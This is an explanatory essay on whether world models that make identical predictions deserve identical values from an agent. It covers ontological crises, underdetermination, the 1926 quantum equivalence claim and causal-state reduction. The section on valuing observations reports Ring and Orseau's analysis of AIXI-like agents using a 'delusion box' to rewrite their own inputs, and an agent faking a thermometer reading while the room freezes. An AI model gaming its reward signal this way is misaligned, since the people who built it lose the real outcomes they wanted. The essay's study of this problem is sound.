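# Whether world models that make the same predictions describe the same world for an agent's values

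## The question, and four answers open to an agent

A world model describes how the world's states change and what observations they produce. An agent, meaning any person or machine that acts towards a goal, uses its world model to predict the results of its actions. Most of what a world model contains is hidden variables, which are things the agent does not observe directly. Someone looking at a tree, for example, receives light and infers the trunk, the far side and the roots from it. Two models can agree on every observation the agent could ever make and still differ in their hidden variables. An agent can ignore this difference if it only wants to predict, but perhaps not if it wants something to be true of the hidden part of the world.

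### Why a change of model disturbs an agent's values

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, works with a simple kind of world model with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state. The new state then produces an observation, with probabilities that depend only on that state. The agent's sensors and motors stay the same whichever model it uses, so all its models share the same possible actions and observations, but each model has its own hidden states.

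A utility function assigns a number to each state of a model, or to each history of states, according to how much the agent values it. If the agent later replaces the model, the function may be undefined on the new model's states. De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep some region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so a programmer can write a utility function that equals 1 if the atoms move as they do at, say, 20 °C, and 0 otherwise. Then the agent learns quantum physics. In its new model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The function now assigns no number to any state, not even 0, so the agent cannot rank its plans.

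De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. To resolve it, the agent must translate its values by building a utility function for the new model from the one it had for the old. De Blanc's own method is a numerical search for the closest map between the two sets of hidden states. Even the reply that there is no crisis, since rooms still have temperatures after quantum mechanics, relies on a translation, because it picks out something in the quantum model and counts it as the old temperature. Sometimes the new model contains nothing suitable. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts but has to act in a world without ghosts.

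### Valuing observations alone

An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about what it observes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, is such an agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises a reward signal that it receives with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions defined on histories of actions and observations. The set of possible observations is fixed, so no discovery in physics can leave such a function undefined.

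It also makes models with the same predictions interchangeable. A plan's expected utility is the sum, over possible histories, of each history's probability multiplied by its utility, so two models that give every history the same probability also give the plan the same expected utility. For example, if an agent assigns utility 1 to a thermometer reading of 20 °C and 0 to any other reading, and both of its models give the 20 °C reading a probability of 0.9, then the expected utility is 0.9 under either model.

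De Blanc rejects this solution. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its surroundings, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may set out to manipulate. An agent that values its thermometer reading, for example, would have reason to feed itself a steady 20 °C even while the room froze. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analyzes a version of this problem in which AIXI-like agents have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent assigns to such a box existing, and *r* the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *p*, because a working box can deliver the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore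 use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. When *r* is one half, this threshold is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not strict proofs, and one of their four agents is an exception. Their knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is also a function of its history, has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself. So valuing observations does not always lead to self-deception. The more basic objection is that many goals are not about observations. *The Pointers Problem* mentions the wish that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. A person can hold that wish while expecting never to learn whether it came true, and a forged letter saying that it had would not fulfill it.

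### The exact question

De Blanc's agent gives up classical physics because quantum physics predicts better. The case is harder when the new model predicts only equally well. An agent can easily end up with two such models. It might find one that gives the same forecasts as its current model with less computation, or it might hold many models from the start, each with some probability, as de Blanc expects a practical agent would.

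Philosophers of science know the situation as underdetermination: the evidence does not settle which of several rival theories is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts from a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. That rules out six oranges, but it does not separate one orange and eight apples from two oranges and six apples. A look in the bag would. Models that fit the observations made so far equally well, like these two guesses, are data equivalent. Models are empirically equivalent only if they agree on every possible observation. For models A and B of an agent that acts, this means that

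P<sub>A</sub>(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = P<sub>B</sub>(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ)

for every number of steps *t*, every sequence of actions *a* and every sequence of observations *o*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin from a similar condition, with two agents who agree on the probabilities of some observable quantities and explain them by different hidden variables.

An agent has a utility function on the states of A, and B is empirically equivalent to A. When the agent builds a utility function for B, must every plan have the same expected utility under B as under A? If so, the agent can switch between the models freely. If not, switching models may change what the agent does, even though no observation could ever support the switch.

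A standard example of empirical equivalence shows how large the change can be. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest, as Newton believed, or drifts through absolute space at a constant velocity. Put the temperature agent in a Newtonian world, and suppose its programmer defined temperature by the average energy of the air molecules' motion through absolute space. The two models predict the same thermometer readings whatever the agent does. If the universe is at rest, the definition works, and a room whose thermometer reads 20 °C meets the goal. Air molecules at that temperature move at about 500 metres a second. If the universe drifts at 200 metres a second, the drift adds as much energy as 46 degrees of warming would, so the programmer's formula gives about 66 °C for the same room. To meet its goal,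 the agent then has to cool the room until the thermometer reads about −26 °C.

A physicist would say the programmer defined temperature wrongly. Temperature depends on how molecules move relative to the air as a whole, so the drift doesn't affect it. This correction seems obvious because hardly anyone cares about absolute motion. But suppose that in one model the missing person is alive and happy abroad, in another the person is dead, and no trace will ever reach the agent in either case. These two models have the same formal relationship as the models of rest and drift, yet few people would accept that a sensible utility function must give them the same score.

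### Three views of what lies behind the observations

What an agent should make of such pairs depends partly on what claims about unobserved things amount to.

Conventionalism holds that the choice between certain empirically equivalent descriptions is a choice of language, not a question of fact. The view developed around geometry. *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (2026) explains that a theory can replace one geometry of space with another and add forces to compensate, so that every observable path of a body stays the same. According to Stump (2024), Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician most associated with the view, applied it only to the measurement of space and a few principles of physics.

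Verificationism, a broader view, holds that a statement's meaning consists entirely of the observations that would confirm or refute it. Leitgeb's *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* defends Rudolf Carnap's version, which says that a sentence has meaning only if it is verifiable, and that its meaning is the method of its verification.

Scientific realism holds that theories make true or false claims about unobserved things, and that we can have good reason to believe those claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments: the world exists independently of minds, claims about unobservable things should be read literally, and our best theories give us knowledge of those things.

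### Four responses

An agent that holds one of these views still needs a policy for a particular pair of models. In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) distinguish four responses a person can have when two theories seem impossible to decide between. The responses differ in whether the person accepts that the evidence leaves the choice open and whether they choose anyway. Frost-Arnold and Magnus wrote about scientists and belief, so the last column below extends their scheme to an agent's values.

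| Response | Does the evidence leave a real choice open? | Does the agent pick one model? | What the agent does with its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: suspend judgement | Yes | No | Keeps a utility function for each model and acts without knowing which applies |
| Fideist: believe one on faith | Yes | Yes | Uses the utility function of the model it believes and disregards the other |
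| Gnostic: find further reasons to prefer one | No | Yes | Relies on the utility function of the better-supported model |
| Identical rivals: declare them the same theory | No | No | Gives both models the same values, and rewrites any utility function that scores them differently |

Suppose the agnostic agent in the Newtonian room gives rest and drift equal probability and gets a utility of 1 for coming within a degree of its target, and 0 otherwise. Holding the thermometer at 20 °C and holding it at −26 °C then both have an expected utility of one half, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Holding it halfway between, at −3 °C, has a utility of 0 under either model. Frost-Arnold and Magnus say only that people whose actions depend on the difference between the models "muddle along" in their uncertainty.

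A fideist agent avoids this trouble by believing that the universe is at rest, so it keeps the room at 20 °C. But a second agent could believe in the drift with equal justification and keep its room at −26 °C.

The gnostic agent also ends up with one model, and it can give reasons for its choice. Frost-Arnold and Magnus describe this as a standard move of realists, who also judge theories by simplicity, explanatory power or success with novel predictions. AIXI has a built-in preference for simplicity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it treats simpler environments as exponentially more likely before any evidence arrives. Each additional bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's probability. If stating the speed and direction of the drift takes ten more bits than stating that the universe is at rest, rest starts out 1,024 times as probable, and no later observation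 can change the ratio. An agent that weighed its two utility functions in that proportion would keep the room at 20 °C. The ratio has no practical effect on AIXI itself, because AIXI values only its reward signal and both models predict the same rewards. A preference between equivalent models affects behaviour only if the agent cares about hidden variables.

The identical rivals response, which declares the models to be the same theory, restricts the agent's values. The other three responses, suspending judgement, taking a model on faith and finding further reasons, concern only how much weight a model gets. If rest and drift are one theory in two wordings, it is a mistake for a utility function to score them differently, and the agent has to redefine temperature by motion relative to the air. Sometimes this response is plainly right. A theory in French and its German translation describe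 the same world, and switching from metric to imperial units should not change what anyone wants. For a verificationist, the response is right whenever two theories share all their observable consequences, which would include the two stories about the missing person. Conventionalists reserve it for particular kinds of pair. Realists can accept it too, but only where they have grounds to think the apparent difference is unreal, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus offer considerations for judging that but no rule.

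An agent with two such models should first check that their predictions agree for every action open to it, not just the ones it has tried. It can then strip each model down to the distinctions that change its predictions and see whether the remaining hidden variables match up. These steps settle many cases without any philosophy. Next, the agent should check whether its utility function ever gives different numbers to states that it would have to merge. If it doesn't, the agent can use either model. Otherwise, the agent needs to consider the arguments for and against treating equivalent models as one, and it needs some way to tell a difference of wording from a difference of fact. If the question remains open, the agent still has to choose an action.

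## Checking that two models really make the same predictions

Two models can match every observation an agent has made and still disagree about the next one. Such models are data equivalent but not empirically equivalent. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls this distinction crucial because data equivalence is so easy to get. Pierre Duhem showed that one can always construct a data-equivalent rival to an accepted theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to drawing curves through points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many more. A hundred noon readings of 20 °C fit both a constant temperature and a curve that passes through all hundred points and reaches 60 °C on day 101. An agent that treated models as interchangeable because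 they fit its records equally well would treat these two forecasts as the same.

Empirical equivalence is much harder to achieve. Worrall points out that theories with all the same observational consequences must also agree on many clearly theoretical claims. *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* (Newton-Smith 1978) quotes a passage in which the American philosopher W. V. Quine described an even larger body of evidence. It contains every true sentence that reports an observable event at some date and place, whether or not an observer was there. These sentences are all the possible data. Quine held that even they do not fix a theory of physics: "Theory can still vary though all possible observations be fixed."

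Quine believed that every theory has rivals of this kind. Newton-Smith finds no good argument for that, but defends the weaker claim that some theories do. In one of his examples, time runs in a straight line and history repeats itself exactly, forever. In the rival theory, time is closed like a circle and each event happens once. People would have the same experiences and memories under either theory. An agent deciding whether to switch models needs only the weaker claim, because it only has to determine whether two particular models are rivals of this kind.

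### What an agent has to specify first

To apply the formal condition for empirical equivalence, the agent needs a list of possible observations and a list of possible actions. Whether two models meet the condition can depend on what those lists include.

Newton-Smith doubts that a sharp line separates observational from theoretical statements. Statements are observational to a greater or lesser degree, so whether two theories count as empirically equivalent depends on where someone draws the line. For an artificial agent, the natural place to draw it is at the output of its sensors, but the sensors' precision still matters. An agent whose thermometer reports whole degrees may be unable to distinguish two models that predict temperatures a tenth of a degree apart.

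The agent also has to decide whose observations count. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* explains that van Fraassen defines what is observable relative to a community, so a community with greater powers of observation can observe more. In the case of the missing person, the two stories predict the same observations for the agent but not for the neighbours. By Quine's standard, which ignores whether anyone was in a position to look, the stories are not empirically equivalent. A verificationist who counted everyone's possible observations could therefore distinguish them. Counting everyone's observations would not help distinguish Newton's universe at rest from his universe in drift, because the theory implies that no observer anywhere could tell which one they lived in.

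The condition requires agreement over every number of steps, but a finite calculation can check this for models with finitely many hidden states. If one model has *n* hidden states and the other has *m*, and they agree on all sequences of up to *n* + *m* − 1 steps, then they agree on all longer sequences. For any sequence of actions and observations, we can list the probability, for each hidden state of each model, of seeing those observations and ending in that state. The models agree on the sequence if the first *n* numbers in this list have the same sum as the other *m*. At most *n* + *m* such lists can be independent, and once sequences that are one step longer add no new independent list, still longer sequences never will. Every other list is a weighted sum of the independent ones, so if the models agree on those, they agree on every sequence. For two models with five hidden states each,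 it is enough to compare sequences of up to nine steps.

The agent can check this by calculation, without observing any outcomes, if it knows the probabilities in both models exactly. If it has estimated them from data, it can conclude only that the models agree approximately, and small differences may add up over a long plan.

The last item to specify is the set of actions. Quine left out observations that people would have made in experiments they never performed, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected. An agent has to include such observations, because it chooses a plan by comparing the results of several actions, only one of which it will take.

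### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Suppose X and Y are two bits, each equal to 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. In one model, X is a fair coin toss and causes Y, which copies it with probability 0.9. In another, Y causes X in the same way. In a third, neither causes the other, but both depend on a hidden fair bit, which X always copies and Y copies with probability 0.9.

An agent that only observes cannot tell these three models apart, because they all give a probability of 0.45 to both bits being 1, 0.45 to both being 0, and 0.05 to each of the two cases where the bits differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an everyday example of the same problem. If children who play violent video games more are also more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as being bullied, may cause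 both.

If the agent itself sets the bit X to 1, this disconnects X from whatever normally determines it, so Y responds only if X is a cause of Y.

| Model | Chance that Y = 1 when the agent sees X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when the agent sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 when the agent sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden bit causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

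These differences matter even to an agent that cares only about what it observes. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if it sees Y = 1, and loses 0.2 if it sets X. Leaving X alone has an expected utility of 0.5 under every model. Setting X to 1 has an expected utility of 0.7 if X causes Y, and 0.3 if it does not. The rule that models with the same predictions give the same expected utility for an agent like AIXI still holds, but these models make the same predictions only when the agent watches without setting X.

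A short experiment would usually settle the matter. If the agent sets X to 1 ten times and sees Y = 1 in nine of them, the odds that X causes Y rise about fortyfold against either alternative. If it can't set X or Y, and never will be able to, the three models are equivalent for that agent. If it later gains the ability, it has to check again. Two models can also agree on every experiment and still differ on some causal questions, such as which particular people a treatment harmed.

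### Why a finding of equivalence may not last

A completed check covers only the observations and actions on the agent's lists. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that no such list is final, and that other philosophers had therefore greatly overstated the importance of empirical equivalence. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) sets out the three premises of their argument.

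The first premise is that what people can observe depends on their knowledge and technology, so a theory's unobservable consequences may become observable when someone builds a new instrument. The second is that a theory usually yields observable predictions only in combination with auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions about, for example, how instruments work or how the objects under study interact with their surroundings. The third is that these auxiliaries change as scientists reject some and discover others.

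Singh illustrates the argument with continental drift, the theory that every region of the Earth's surface once had a different latitude and longitude. The theory includes nothing about magnetism, but iron-bearing rock can preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when the rock formed. With this auxiliary assumption, the theory predicts that the magnetism of old rock in a region will be aligned differently than the region's present position would suggest. A geologist who knew nothing about magnetism in rocks could not have derived that prediction, and might have concluded that no rock measurement was relevant to the theory.

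Two theories that make the same predictions now may therefore make different predictions later, even if neither theory changes. Singh points out that Laudan and Leplin sometimes seem to claim that no rival theories are empirically equivalent, and sometimes only that any judgement of equivalence could be revised. Their premises support only the second claim, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions might change without ever making a given pair of theories differ in their predictions.

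An obvious way to try to hold the auxiliary assumptions fixed is to include them in the theories. Magnus (2005) gives an example in *Background Theories and Total Science*. An observer on the shore watches a ship sail away and loses sight of the hull before the mast. This is evidence that the Earth is round, but only if light travels in straight lines. If the Earth were flat and light sagged towards the ground, the observer would see the same thing. The theory of a round Earth with straight light and the theory of a flat Earth with sagging light therefore make the same prediction about the ship, but their other predictions may differ. Someone who defends the flat Earth this way has to change optics, which is connected to so much of the rest of science that the change may produce false predictions elsewhere.

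John Earman, another philosopher of science, objects to using background theories in this way. If the background theory is in question, each rival is now a combination of an original theory and a background theory, so the scientist has changed the question. If it is not in question, the scientist is being dogmatic, since the background theory goes beyond the evidence just as the original rivals did. Magnus rejects both objections. He argues that replacing a question the evidence cannot settle with one it can is a good way to make progress, and that a scientist can hold an accepted theory fixed during one investigation and remain willing to question it in another.

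Defenders of underdetermination have gone further and compared the whole of science at once. Magnus calls such a package a Total Science, and Quine (1975) called it a system of the world in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. If two Total Sciences are equivalent, there is no background theory outside them that could tell them apart. Magnus replies that nobody ever chooses between such packages, because people always treat some things as settled while they question others. It is not even clear that anyone has a Total Science, since a physicist may believe both relativity and quantum mechanics, which are inconsistent with each other.

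This reply works better for people than for idealised agents. A world model of de Blanc's kind is a Total Science for a very small world, since it assigns a probability to every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions without needing auxiliary hypotheses. If two such models are equivalent, the agent cannot learn a new auxiliary that separates them, because it has no beliefs apart from the model. Practical agents are more like Magnus's physicist, with separate and partly conflicting models of different subjects. Changing instruments are a problem for both kinds of agent, since the sensors and motors of de Blanc's agent are fixed only by assumption.

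### Judging equivalence against stated assumptions

Frost-Arnold and Magnus keep the idea of empirical equivalence without claiming that it is permanent. They compare standard particle physics with a theory that adds an undetectable dragon in a garage. The two have the same observable consequences as long as nothing can detect the dragon. Someone might invent a "dragonometer" a century from now, but nothing we know suggests that such a device is possible. So it is reasonable to call the theories equivalent given present assumptions about what people can observe. The same reasoning applies to rest and drift, which an imaginary "übergyroscope" could tell apart.

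An agent can adopt this policy by saying that models A and B agree given particular sensors, actions and background theories. Laudan and Leplin's argument does not refute such a verdict, but it does show which changes should lead the agent to check again. Some defenders of underdetermination reply that a theory may always have some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. That matters to someone deciding whether to believe a theory at all, but it does not help an agent that needs to know whether two particular models will keep making the same predictions.

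A conditional verdict is useful only if the agent can reverse it. Suppose the temperature agent decides that rest and drift are the same, rewrites its utility function accordingly and deletes the original. If someone then builds an übergyroscope, the agent can recover the distinction between the two models but not what it once wanted in each. Keeping the original function takes a little memory and avoids this loss.

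### Quantum mechanics in 1926

Physicists have judged too early that two theories were equivalent. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Paul Dirac developed matrix mechanics, which uses infinite tables of numbers to calculate the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit. Early in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, which describes an electron as a vibrating cloud of charge and matter. That March he published a supposed proof that the two theories were "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view". Textbooks and histories repeated the claim for decades.

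Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were not mathematically or empirically equivalent in 1926. Matrix mechanics had nothing that corresponded to the state of an atom. Wave mechanics had no equation for how a system changes over time until June, three months after the proof. There was also very little evidence that the two theories made the same predictions. The only measured data that both had accounted for were four frequencies of light from hydrogen. Beyond that, they agreed about the orbital angular momentum of electrons and the energies of a few idealised systems.

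Muller describes an experiment on which they would have disagreed. Put a charge detector in some region of space near an electron. Schrödinger's theory spreads the electron's charge *e* over a cloud, so the detector should register only the part of the cloud inside the region:

charge detected = *e* × ∫<sub>region</sub> |ψ|² d³*r*

Here ψ is the wave function, and the integral over all space is 1. If the region contains 30% of the cloud, the detector should read 0.3*e*. Matrix mechanics gave no reason to expect a detector to find anything but a whole *e*. Measurements have only ever found whole multiples of *e*, which counts against the cloud. In the summer of 1926 Born used wave mechanics to calculate how particles scatter off atoms, which matrix mechanics could not predict.

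The two theories became equivalent only with John von Neumann's reformulation of quantum mechanics, completed in 1932. By then physicists had removed parts of both theories and added new ones. Not every historian agrees that Schrödinger was aiming at an equivalence as strict as the one Muller tests, but the disagreement over the charge detector does not depend on what Schrödinger intended.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus count treating the two theories as one as fruitful for physics, because the successors of both theories were two expressions of a single formalism. An agent with values defined on one of the 1926 theories might have fared worse. Suppose it wanted less than half of an electron's charge inside a certain box. That goal has a meaning in wave mechanics but not in matrix mechanics, which had no way to describe a region of space. An agent that accepted the equivalence proof in March 1926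 would have had to treat its goal as a matter of wording, when the choice of theory still affected what a detector should read.

### Signs that the verdict is premature

The 1926 case suggests three things to check for. The first is that only a small part of the models' predictions has been compared. Four frequencies were a poor sample of what a theory of atoms has to cover. The second is that one model makes a prediction where the other makes none, as with Born's collisions. This fails the formal condition, which requires both models to give the same probability, but it is easy to miss because the models don't contradict each other. The third is that one of the models is still changing. The theories that von Neumann showed to be equivalent had changed since Schrödinger compared them.

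The example of the two bits also shows that it matters where the evidence came from. If an agent has only watched, or has always acted the same way, its records provide little evidence about what would happen if it did something else. An agent that has never set X has not tested whether the models agree about setting X, however long its records are.

How safely we can treat two models as equivalent also depends on why we can't detect the difference between them. Frost-Arnold and Magnus contrast neutrinos with absolute velocity. Before anyone had built a neutrino detector, physicists had good reason to expect that improving technology would make one possible, so it would have been rash to treat theories with and without neutrinos as equivalent. A more powerful microscope would not help detect absolute velocity, which would take an instrument that worked in some entirely new way. It is therefore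 much safer to conclude that rest and drift are equivalent, though still not certain. Bohmian mechanics, a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics, requires bodies to have absolute velocities, and if physicists came to accept it, they would have to reopen the question.

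## Reducing a model to the distinctions that change its predictions

Two models that make the same predictions can differ in size, because one may contain details that don't affect its predictions. An agent can remove such details from both models before comparing their hidden variables, keeping a distinction only if it changes some prediction. This rule is called predictive minimality, and computational mechanics, a field on the border of physics and information theory, makes it exact. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the field's central theorems for an observer who only watches, and later work extends them to agents that act.

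### Grouping pasts that predict the same future

The method uses only the probabilities of observations, not the hidden variables of any model. Take a source that emits one symbol at each step, with statistics that stay the same over time. Its past is the whole sequence up to now, and its future is everything that follows. Two pasts *x* and *x*′ go into the same group exactly when they give every possible future the same probability:

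*x* ~ *x*′ if and only if P(future | *x*) = P(future | *x*′)

Each group is called a causal state.

The condition covers futures of every length, so it can separate pasts that give the same prediction for the next symbol. Suppose a source repeats 001 forever. The next symbol is certain to be 0 both after a 1 and after a 1 followed by a single 0, so an observer who looks one step ahead would group these two pasts together. But the next two symbols are 00 in the first case and 01 in the second, so the two pasts belong to different causal states. A third state contains the pasts that end in 00. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a model that only has to predict a few steps ahead can sometimes need fewer states.

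The next step is to define how the source moves between groups. When a new symbol arrives, the past becomes one symbol longer, and the longer past belongs to some causal state. Which one it belongs to depends only on the old state and the new symbol *s*, because

P(future | *x* followed by *s*) = P(*s*, then that future | *x*) / P(*s* | *x*)

and both probabilities on the right are the same for every past in the old state. An agent can therefore keep track of the causal state without storing the whole past. The causal states, together with the probability of each symbol and move, make up a complete model of the source, known as an ε-machine.

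A simple example is a source that never emits two 0s in a row and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues (2011), in *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes*, call it the Golden Mean Process. If the last symbol was 1, the next is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. If the last symbol was 0, the next must be 1. Earlier symbols make no difference, so all the infinitely many pasts fall into two causal states:

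- **State A** (the last symbol was 1): the source emits 1 and stays in A, or emits 0 and moves to B, with probability ½ each.
- **State B** (the last symbol was 0): the source emits 1 and moves to A.

Let *a* be the fraction of time the source spends in A. It enters A after every visit to B and after half of its visits to A, so *a* = (1 − *a*) + *a*/2. This gives *a* = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for B.

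The memory a model uses is the entropy of its states, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each state. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the source's current state. Here the two states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3, or 0.918 bits.

### Why no equally good predictor is smaller

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of dividing pasts into groups. Let S be the current causal state, R the current group under some rival division, and F<sub>L</sub> the next *L* symbols. H(F<sub>L</sub> | R) is the average uncertainty about those symbols that remains for someone who knows R. The first theorem holds that no rival predicts better:

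H(F<sub>L</sub> | S) ≤ H(F<sub>L</sub> | R) for every *L*

R is computed from the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the past does. The causal state gives the same forecast as the whole past, so no rival can predict the future better.

The second theorem concerns rivals that predict equally well for every *L*. They need at least as much memory:

H(R) ≥ H(S)

If a rival puts pasts from two different causal states into one group, its forecast for the group is an average of two different forecasts, which adds uncertainty. If we merge A and B in the example, the merged model gives a 1 the same probability, 2/3, at every step, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. If we keep them apart, the uncertainty is 1 bit in A and zero in B, which averages 0.667 bits over time. A rival that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only divide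 them further. Each of its groups then determines the causal state, so its groups have at least as much entropy as the causal states.

According to the third theorem, a rival that predicts equally well and uses the same amount of memory has the same states as the causal-state model, under different names. Because their entropies are equal, the causal state and the rival's group determine each other, except for pasts with probability zero. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* says that any other minimal summary of the past that suffices for prediction "just relabels the same states". *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (2018) adds that the causal-state model has the fewest states of any finite predictor.

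Causal states depend only on the probabilities of observations, so an agent with two empirically equivalent models will derive the same causal states from both. Any remaining differences between the models are unnecessary for prediction.

### Removing a hidden coin toss

Suppose someone adds a hidden coin to the two-state model. It lands heads or tails whenever the source emits a 0, and nothing that happens later depends on it. State B becomes two states, B-heads and B-tails, each with probability 1/6. Both emit a 1 and return to A.

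| Model | Probabilities of its states | Bits stored | Uncertainty about the next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B merged | 1 | 0 | 0.918 bits |
| A and B | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 bits |
| A, B-heads and B-tails | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.252 | 0.667 bits |

The three-state model records one coin toss a third of the time, so it stores an extra third of a bit on average, but its predictions are no better.

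*The Elusive Present* (Ara, James and Crutchfield, 2015) explains that in a minimal model, every pair of states must give a different probability to at least one sequence of symbols. B-heads and B-tails fail this test, so the distinction between them is surplus. We can find such pairs mechanically. We first group states that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split any group whose members differ in their chances of moving to the other groups, and repeat until no more splits are needed. In the example, the first step separates A from the two B states. Both B states always lead to A, so the procedure stops and merges them. Merging states that behave alike is called bisimulation.

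The calculation does not use the agent's utility function. It would merge the two states even if B-heads meant that the missing person was alive and happy and B-tails meant that the person was dead. The merger preserves the agent's values only if its utility function gave both states the same score.

Reduction also discards facts that the agent has observed. A rival model could split B by whether the last three symbols were 010 or 110, instead of by a hidden coin. These sequences are equally common, so the split states again have probabilities of 1/6, and the model again stores 1.252 bits. The agent can tell the two sequences apart from its records, but the distinction doesn't help it predict anything. An agent that cares about the past as well as the future has to keep a record of the past outside the reduced model.

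### Hidden variables that the past does not reveal

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems do not strictly apply to the hidden coin, because they compare the causal states only with other ways of grouping past observations, and no past observation reveals how the coin landed. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove a result that does apply. If a model's state gives no information about future observations beyond what the agent's past observations and its actions already give, merging states that behave alike leads to the causal states. The hidden coin meets this condition because seeing it would not improve anyone's predictions.

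Other hidden variables would improve predictions for someone who could see them. Suppose the source in the example tosses its coin one step early. The new model has two states, "next is 1" and "next is 0". After emitting a 1, the source tosses a fair coin to choose between them. After emitting a 0, it always moves to "next is 1". This model produces the same sequences with the same probabilities as the model with A and B. Its states also have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so it stores the same 0.918 bits.

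We can't merge states in either model, but the models are not relabellings of each other. After a 1, the first model is certainly in A, while the early-toss model could be in either of its states. The models differ in whether the next symbol has already been decided, and no observation could settle which is right. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the early-toss model's state isn't a function of the past.

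The agent can still reduce the early-toss model if it first replaces the hidden state with its own beliefs about that state. After a 1, it gives the two hidden states probability ½ each. After a 0, it is certain that the state is "next is 1". Only these two sets of beliefs ever occur, and they correspond to A and B. Rosas and colleagues show that an agent can replace hidden states with beliefs in any model that meets their definition, and then merge the beliefs that give the same forecasts. But the reduced model describes what the agent can expect and no longer includes whether the coin has landed.

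This kind of reduction can increase the memory a model needs. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares the memory needed to predict a sequence with the memory needed to generate one. Take a source in which each binary symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.55. To predict it, an observer has to remember the last symbol, which takes 1 bit. The paper describes a generator, proposed by Löhr, that needs less memory. We can think of it as choosing a state at random after each symbol. With probability 0.1 it enters a state that repeats that symbol, and with probability 0.9 it enters a state that tosses a fair coin to produce the next one. The chance of a repeat is then 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. In the coin-tossing state, the generator doesn't have to remember the last symbol. It is in that state with probability 0.9 and in each of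 the two repeating states with probability 0.05, so it stores only 0.569 bits.

Ruebeck and colleagues found a smaller generator with just two states, which stores about 0.44 bits in this case. Neither generator lets an observer predict with less memory, because the observer can't tell from the sequence which state the generator is in. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) explains that the information needed to generate a sequence is at most the information needed to predict it, and at least the information that the past gives about the future. Here that lower bound is only 0.007 bits.

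### A minimal model is minimal for a particular task

When an agent acts, its past includes its own actions. Two pasts then share a causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. If the agent considers fewer actions, its reduced model may be smaller.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one hidden bit. One action sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and another leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If readings are correct 90% of the time, a first reading of 1 after a toss raises the probability that the bit is 1 to 0.9. A second 1 raises it to 0.988, and a third to 0.9986. Each further 1 changes the agent's forecast slightly, so the agent needs infinitely many causal states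 to predict a world with only two hidden states.

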